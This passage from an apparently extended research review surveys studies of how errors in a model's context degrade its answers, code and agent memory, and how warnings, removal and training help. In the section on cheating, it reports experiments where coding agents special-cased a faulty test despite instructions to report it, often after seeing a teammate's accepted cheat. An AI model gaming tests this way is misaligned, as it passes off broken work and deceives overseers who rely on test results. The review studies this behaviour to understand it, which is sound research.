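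The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Without reasoning, models made more mistakes at turn 100 when their history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The accuracy of very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 also fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Conversation length does not explain this drop, because these models were almost perfect after a correct history.

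Of the experiments with wrong solutions, this one supports the competence reading best. Each new total is a different number, so repeating an old answer can't explain the mistakes, and the invented errors didn't teach an obvious alternative rule. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. But they measured new mistakes only on the same task, and the competence reading also predicts worse answers to unrelated requests. A test of that would be simple to add.

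Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that the models may work out each turn from scratch. The models' written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, which supports the second explanation.

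This seems to conflict with *Contextual Drag*, where Qwen3 models also reasoned and still lost many points, but the tasks differ. In the running total, a model can start again from the words and ignore its previous answers. In *Contextual Drag*, the prompt includes a failed attempt at the same problem and an instruction to examine it, so the attempt's ideas enter the model's reasoning. Reasoning seems to protect a model less reliably from mistakes it has to read closely than from mistakes it can ignore.

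The harm can build up when a model revises its own work. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem, then repeatedly gave it its latest solution and asked for a new one. Accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among independent solutions improved it.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20 to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. That looks more like repeating one unsuccessful strategy than a general loss of accuracy. An agent with no better idea might have done the same without any influence from its history.

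### Errors in an agent's memory

Some agents store a record of each finished task and retrieve the most similar records when a new task arrives. The retrieved records, including any mistakes in them, serve as in-context examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding what to store, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network.

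| What the agent stores | Health records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every task in memory led to worse performance than adding nothing new, at least for the first two agents. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its past outputs with the correct paths, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every task, the gap between the two versions widened over time because new mistakes entered the memory and influenced later tasks.

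The agent probably copied from similar cases, as GPT-J did when it repeated the label of the nearest review. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Replacing the stored outputs is a better test, but it shows only that the errors did harm, not whether the agent reproduced them.

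An agent can also store general rules that it infers from its records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that a bad rule can then return after it is deleted. For example, a household agent might infer that it should look for the microwave in the cabinets. It follows this rule in later tasks, so the records of those tasks show it searching cabinets. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from those records.

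Across three sets of tasks and three models, agents that stored only records succeeded 53.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only rules and 49.3% for those that stored both. Storing rules was especially harmful for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks. It succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded each rule after one use, but only 26.7% when it stored the rules for later.

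These comparisons show the harm from keeping rules in general, because the researchers didn't vary whether the rules were right. To look for inherited errors, they flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules were more likely to be flagged if they had been inferred from the records of tasks that used a flagged rule.

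Wang, Panaganti and Zhou present this as an association, not as proof that bad rules cause more bad rules. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since any rule that agents use on them would look harmful. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether agents reproduce particular errors or just do worse overall.

### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

Agents that work in teams also see one another's solutions, some of which break the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by detecting the faulty test's input and returning the value the test expected. Each agent could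 open a file of its teammates' earlier code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

The cheat gave the agents a method, since it showed them code that passed where every honest solution had failed. The method alone had some effect, as the number of agents working alone that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60 when they saw a working cheat with no indication of who had written it.

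Agents also cheated more often when cheating appeared to be accepted. In one experiment, 96% cheated when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but 68% did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate. Agents could also infer permission from the instructions alone. With no teammate's work in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

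The convention reading fits these results best, although here the apparent convention contradicts a written rule. The agents acted as if accepted practice outweighed the instruction. They weren't copying in the narrow sense, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code. The competence reading doesn't fit well either, since writing code to match a faulty test takes deliberate work. But permission doesn't fully explain the cheating. When an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

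Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with no teammate's work in view, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labeled as accepted, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. None of these tests measured whether the agents' honest code became worse, so they do not show a general decline in quality.

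Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference may not hold for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in general. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

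## Warning or training the model about mistakes in its context

A model may follow wrong examples because it has misjudged what the user wants. Under this convention reading, telling the model that the examples contain mistakes should fully restore its performance, because the warning supplies the fact it lacked. Under the competence reading, the warning should help less, at least for a base model, since careless programmers also write comments asking for correct code. If the model is copying the examples, a warning might have no effect, because copying doesn't depend on what the model thinks the user wants.

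A warning can also fail simply because the model doesn't follow instructions well. This may be why a comment telling Codex to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little in OpenAI's 2021 experiment. Codex was trained to continue code, so it would have treated the comment as part of the file rather than as an instruction.

### A draft labelled as wrong

Reasoning models are a better test, because they do follow instructions. In *Contextual Drag*, where one failed attempt at a problem lowered most models' scores, Cheng and colleagues also tried a prompt that repeatedly called the attempt incorrect and told the model not to copy its final answer. These are average scores over the four sets of competition problems:

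| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, model told to check it | Wrong draft, no instruction to check | Wrong draft labelled as wrong, model told to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9% | 48.9% | 47.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 37.1% | 44.1% |
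| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% | 27.7% | 33.5% |

The label recovered roughly half of the loss in the Nemotron and Qwen models. It had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B lost about twice as much with the label as without it. No model recovered completely, so misjudging the user's wishes can't fully explain the loss.

The GPT-OSS results don't isolate the effect of the warning, because the labelled prompt still told the model to go through the wrong draft step by step. That instruction seems to have caused much of the drop in performance. When the prompt had neither the instruction nor the label, GPT-OSS-20B recovered about two-thirds of the performance it had lost. A cleaner test would label the draft and leave the model free to ignore it.

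GPT-OSS-20B could use the label on other tasks. In the Game of 24, it solved 78.3% of the puzzles with no draft, 41.6% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 74.4% with a labelled one. Perhaps the label helped more here because the model can check any candidate answer with simple arithmetic.

On multiple-choice questions, labelling a draft answer as wrong also tells the model that one of the options is incorrect. Nemotron-32B scored 67.2% on a set of general knowledge questions with no draft, 32.7% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 80.3% with a labelled one. It did better with the labelled draft than with none, presumably because it could rule out that option. A recovery in accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't show that the draft has stopped influencing the model.

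### When the model finds the error itself

The original prompt, without the label, asked the model to judge the draft before solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues picked out the answers in which the model correctly judged the draft wrong. In these answers, the Nemotron models did better on the competition problems than they had without a draft. Nemotron-7B averaged 71.4%, compared with 62.3% on the same problems without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did worse, averaging 30.5% compared with 50.3% without a draft.

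The researchers acknowledge that this selection favours high scores. Often the surest way to find out that a mathematical solution is wrong is to solve the problem, so keeping only the answers with a correct verdict tends to keep the attempts that were already going well. The Nemotron results could therefore occur even if the models learned nothing from the mistakes. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing because the model stayed about 20 points below its usual score even though the selection favoured it. In these cases, it had stated that the draft was wrong but often still gave a wrong answer.

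### Advice to coding agents

Coding agents write less secure code when similar code in the project is insecure. Sun and colleagues tested whether a sentence in the prompt could prevent this. They tried a warning ("Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it"), an instruction to follow the project's structure and style, and a reminder of good security practice that didn't mention existing code.

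In the C and C++ projects, agents given no advice had success rates 25 to 49 percentage points lower with insecure code nearby than with secure code nearby. Asking them to follow the existing style widened this gap to between 39 and 55 points, while advising them to be careful or reminding them about security narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. Both kinds of advice helped every agent, but neither eliminated the gap for any of them. After the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt with secure code nearby and in 68% of attempts with insecure code nearby, so the insecure code accounts for all its remaining failures.

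The results for the web applications were more mixed. The advice to be careful brought Claude Opus 5 back to its level with no neighbouring applications, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The advice may have weakened its own effect by also giving the location of the neighbouring applications, which the prompt without advice didn't mention. The request to follow existing style is a fairer comparison because it pointed to the same folder. Compared with that request, the advice to be careful reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones.

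The advice seems to have made the agents rely less on existing code in general, instead of helping them reject the bad parts. That is a reasonable response to a warning as vague as "be careful", which leaves the agent to work out which functions are unsafe. The label in *Contextual Drag*, by contrast, identified the faulty text.

Three of the agents could often find the defect in vulnerable code they had written when the researchers asked them to review it and say whether it contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific defect in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%. The question probably made the defect easier to find because it hinted that something might be wrong. Without it, the agents rarely raised the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible vulnerability in its closing message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three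 agents never did.

So for most of these flaws, the agent had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it while writing the code. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review step after the code is finished. At the rates they measured, one review would still miss a quarter to a third of the flaws.

### Removing the mistake

If a model can't ignore a mistake, a developer can try to remove it before it reaches the model. Dinh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this when the code given as the start of a function contains a bug. The simplest is to delete that code and have the model write the whole function.

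The second method rewrites the most suspicious line first. It gives each word or symbol in the code a score:

suspicion = P(most likely symbol) − P(symbol actually there)

If the model assigns 90% probability to `+` and 5% to the `-` that is actually in the code, the score is 0.85. A second model then rewrites the line with the highest score. The third method lets the model complete the buggy function and passes the finished program to a separate repair model.

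These are the pass rates for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen. Since a real tool wouldn't know in advance whether the code has a bug, the table also shows what each method does to correct code:

| Method | Changed operator: buggy | Changed operator: correct | Contest program: buggy | Contest program: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the code as given | 3.1% | 54.9% | 4.3% | 37.8% |
| Delete the beginning | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
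| Rewrite the suspicious line first | 24.9% | 49.6% | 7.2% | 37.0% |
| Repair the finished program | 23.6% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 19.4% |

Rewriting first is the best compromise. On the changed operators, it gains 21.8 points when there is a bug and loses 5.3 when there isn't. It therefore gives a net gain if more than about 20% of beginnings are buggy, whereas repairing afterwards does so only above about 57%. The repair model specialises in bugs that include wrong operators, which probably explains why it helped so much with the artificial bugs and so little with the bugs from real contests. Deleting the code worked best for the contest bugs, although the pass rate was still below 9%.

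Wrong labels are easier to replace, because the list of possible answers is short. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) used a clean tenth of the available data to train a version of GPT-2 to read ten examples at once and write out corrected labels. The main model, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, then saw the corrected examples. When half the labels in the collection were wrong, GPT-Neo's accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell from 78.4% to 51.5%. With corrected labels, it was 76.2%.

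Kang and colleagues also tried a method closer to a warning, in which they left the labels unchanged but put "high" or "low" next to each one to show a separate classifier's confidence in it. With half the labels wrong, this method gave an accuracy of 58.3%, so marking doubtful labels helped this small base model much less than replacing them did.

When few labels are wrong, correction can add more errors than it removes. On film reviews with five grades, from "terrible" to "great", correction reduced the share of right labels from 90% to 67%. The model's accuracy barely fell, perhaps because most of the new mistakes were near misses, such as "good" for "great".

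For worked solutions, Cheng and colleagues had the models clean up the failed drafts themselves. In one method, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the other, it first wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, then kept only the steps of the draft that fitted the plan. On the GPQA science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no draft, 22.7% with the original draft, 27.0% with the revised one and 58.4% with the filtered one.

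The plan may have helped because the model made it before the draft could have any influence, whereas in revising, the model has to work through the wrong draft first. But revision did better on some of the mathematics problems. Both methods at least double the computation, and neither reliably beat leaving the draft out, so a developer who already knows that an attempt has failed can usually do about as well with less computation by starting over.

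### Training with mistakes in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh, by fine-tuning it on 80,000 examples. In half of them, the draft was wrong, and in its reasoning the model identified the error and then solved the problem as if there had been no draft. In the other half, the draft was right, and the model reused its answer.

After this training, the average score with a wrong draft rose from about 18% to 27%, still far below the 51% that the original model scored with no draft. Most of the improvement came from one set of ten problems. With a correct draft, the average fell from 73% to 48%, so the model no longer benefited from good drafts. On these figures, the training would be worthwhile only if wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones by nearly three to one.

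Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer, raised scores on prompts containing a wrong draft by 2 to 5 points. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a reward doesn't teach the model to abandon a line of reasoning once it has found that the draft is wrong.

Nam and colleagues had more success by putting deliberate errors into the prompts used for reinforcement learning. They trained three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in science or social reasoning. They tested the models on these and other question sets, with a wrong answer either in three earlier assistant turns or in a suggestion from the user. They report that, compared with the same training without errors, accuracy was 43% higher after the assistant's mistakes and 60% higher after the user's. The averages in their table match the 60% figure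 but give about 38% instead of 43%.

These gains are relative; in absolute terms, the table's averages rise from 41% to 56% and from 33% to 52%. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved on the untrained models, so training a model to answer correctly doesn't by itself protect it from a bad prompt. The gains were also uneven. Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models, improved by 18 to 21 points on social reasoning but not at all on the science and general knowledge questions.

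If the suggested answers in training are always wrong, a model can improve on this test by learning to avoid any answer the prompt contains instead of learning to ignore the suggestion. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on GPQA after the assistant's mistakes rose from 4% to 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three options not mentioned. A model that avoids suggested answers would do badly when the user's suggestion was right, so a test with correct suggestions would expose the shortcut.

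The training also did little to help a model correct itself over several attempts. Nam and colleagues explain that the training preserves the accuracy a model would have had without the bad prompt, but a model that fails repeatedly may be unable to solve the problem even without that prompt.

This kind of training has the opposite effect to symbol tuning, which made models rely more on their examples. The poor results with correct drafts suggest that developers can't just reduce this reliance, because a useful model has to depend on its context when the context is right.

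### Mistakes marked as mistakes

Language models can sometimes learn from seeing a wrong solution next to a right one. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, gave seven models eight mathematics problems, each with a solution marked "Incorrect" followed by one marked "Correct", and no explanation of the error. One problem is to find the calories in a box that holds 4 bags of 20 cookies, with 20 calories in each cookie. The incorrect solution finds 400 calories in a bag and then divides by 4. The correct one multiplies 80 cookies by 20 to get 1,600.

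Showing incorrect solutions alongside correct ones worked better in most cases than showing only the correct ones, and better on average than also explaining each mistake. Adding more correct examples instead didn't make up the difference, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having a longer prompt.

Much of the improvement was in tasks that directly involve mistakes. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, corrected 31.1% of wrong solutions to school mathematics problems after seeing the marked pairs, compared with 17.2% after seeing only correct solutions. This gain is to be expected, since the pairs show what a correction looks like. But the model's accuracy at solving new problems of the same kind fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. Llama 3 70B did improve at solving new problems, though modestly, by between 0.3 and 4.5 points on the four datasets.

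Another approach turns the mistakes into written advice. In *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt each example problem 15 times and kept the wrong answers. The model then compared these with the correct solution and wrote general lessons, such as rounding numbers only at the end of a calculation. The final prompt contained the correct examples and the lessons, but not the mistakes.

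GPT-4 improved from 72.1% to 79.6% on questions that require calculating with facts from a passage, but by only about a point on two sets of mathematics problems. Gemini Pro got worse on one of the tests, apparently because its lessons were too specific to the examples. Open models of the time wrote sensible lessons but didn't follow them. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with prompts that contained no advice, so good advice about the task that wasn't based on mistakes might have produced some of GPT-4's improvement too.

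Why would marked mistakes help when unmarked ones do harm? The film reviews suggest an answer. With marks, an example would look like this:

```
Review: I left after forty minutes.
Incorrect label: positive
Correct label: negative
```

The prompt would end with a new review and the words "Correct label:". In the examples, every label after those words is right, so a model that adopts the examples' convention will answer correctly, and so will one that copies from the same place in a similar example. A model that matches the author's competence should also do well, because this author can tell correct labels from wrong ones. In an ordinary list with flipped labels, the wrong labels are where the model has to put its own answer, so continuing the pattern means giving another wrong answer.

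Marking wrong labels also changes which rule the examples support. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, each flipped label multiplied the odds for the flipped rule by 9. A flipped label that the prompt reliably marks as wrong lowers those odds instead. If there are only two labels and "positive" is wrong, the right one must be "negative", so the example supports the normal rule.

This doesn't explain why the label in *Contextual Drag* worked so poorly, but two other differences might. The draft in that paper was an attempt at the same problem the model had to solve, so its steps were relevant enough to borrow, and it came without a correct solution to show where it had gone wrong. In the pairs that Alazraki and colleagues used, the mistakes came from other problems and the correction followed immediately. Showing marked mistakes from other problems without their corrections would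 separate these two explanations.
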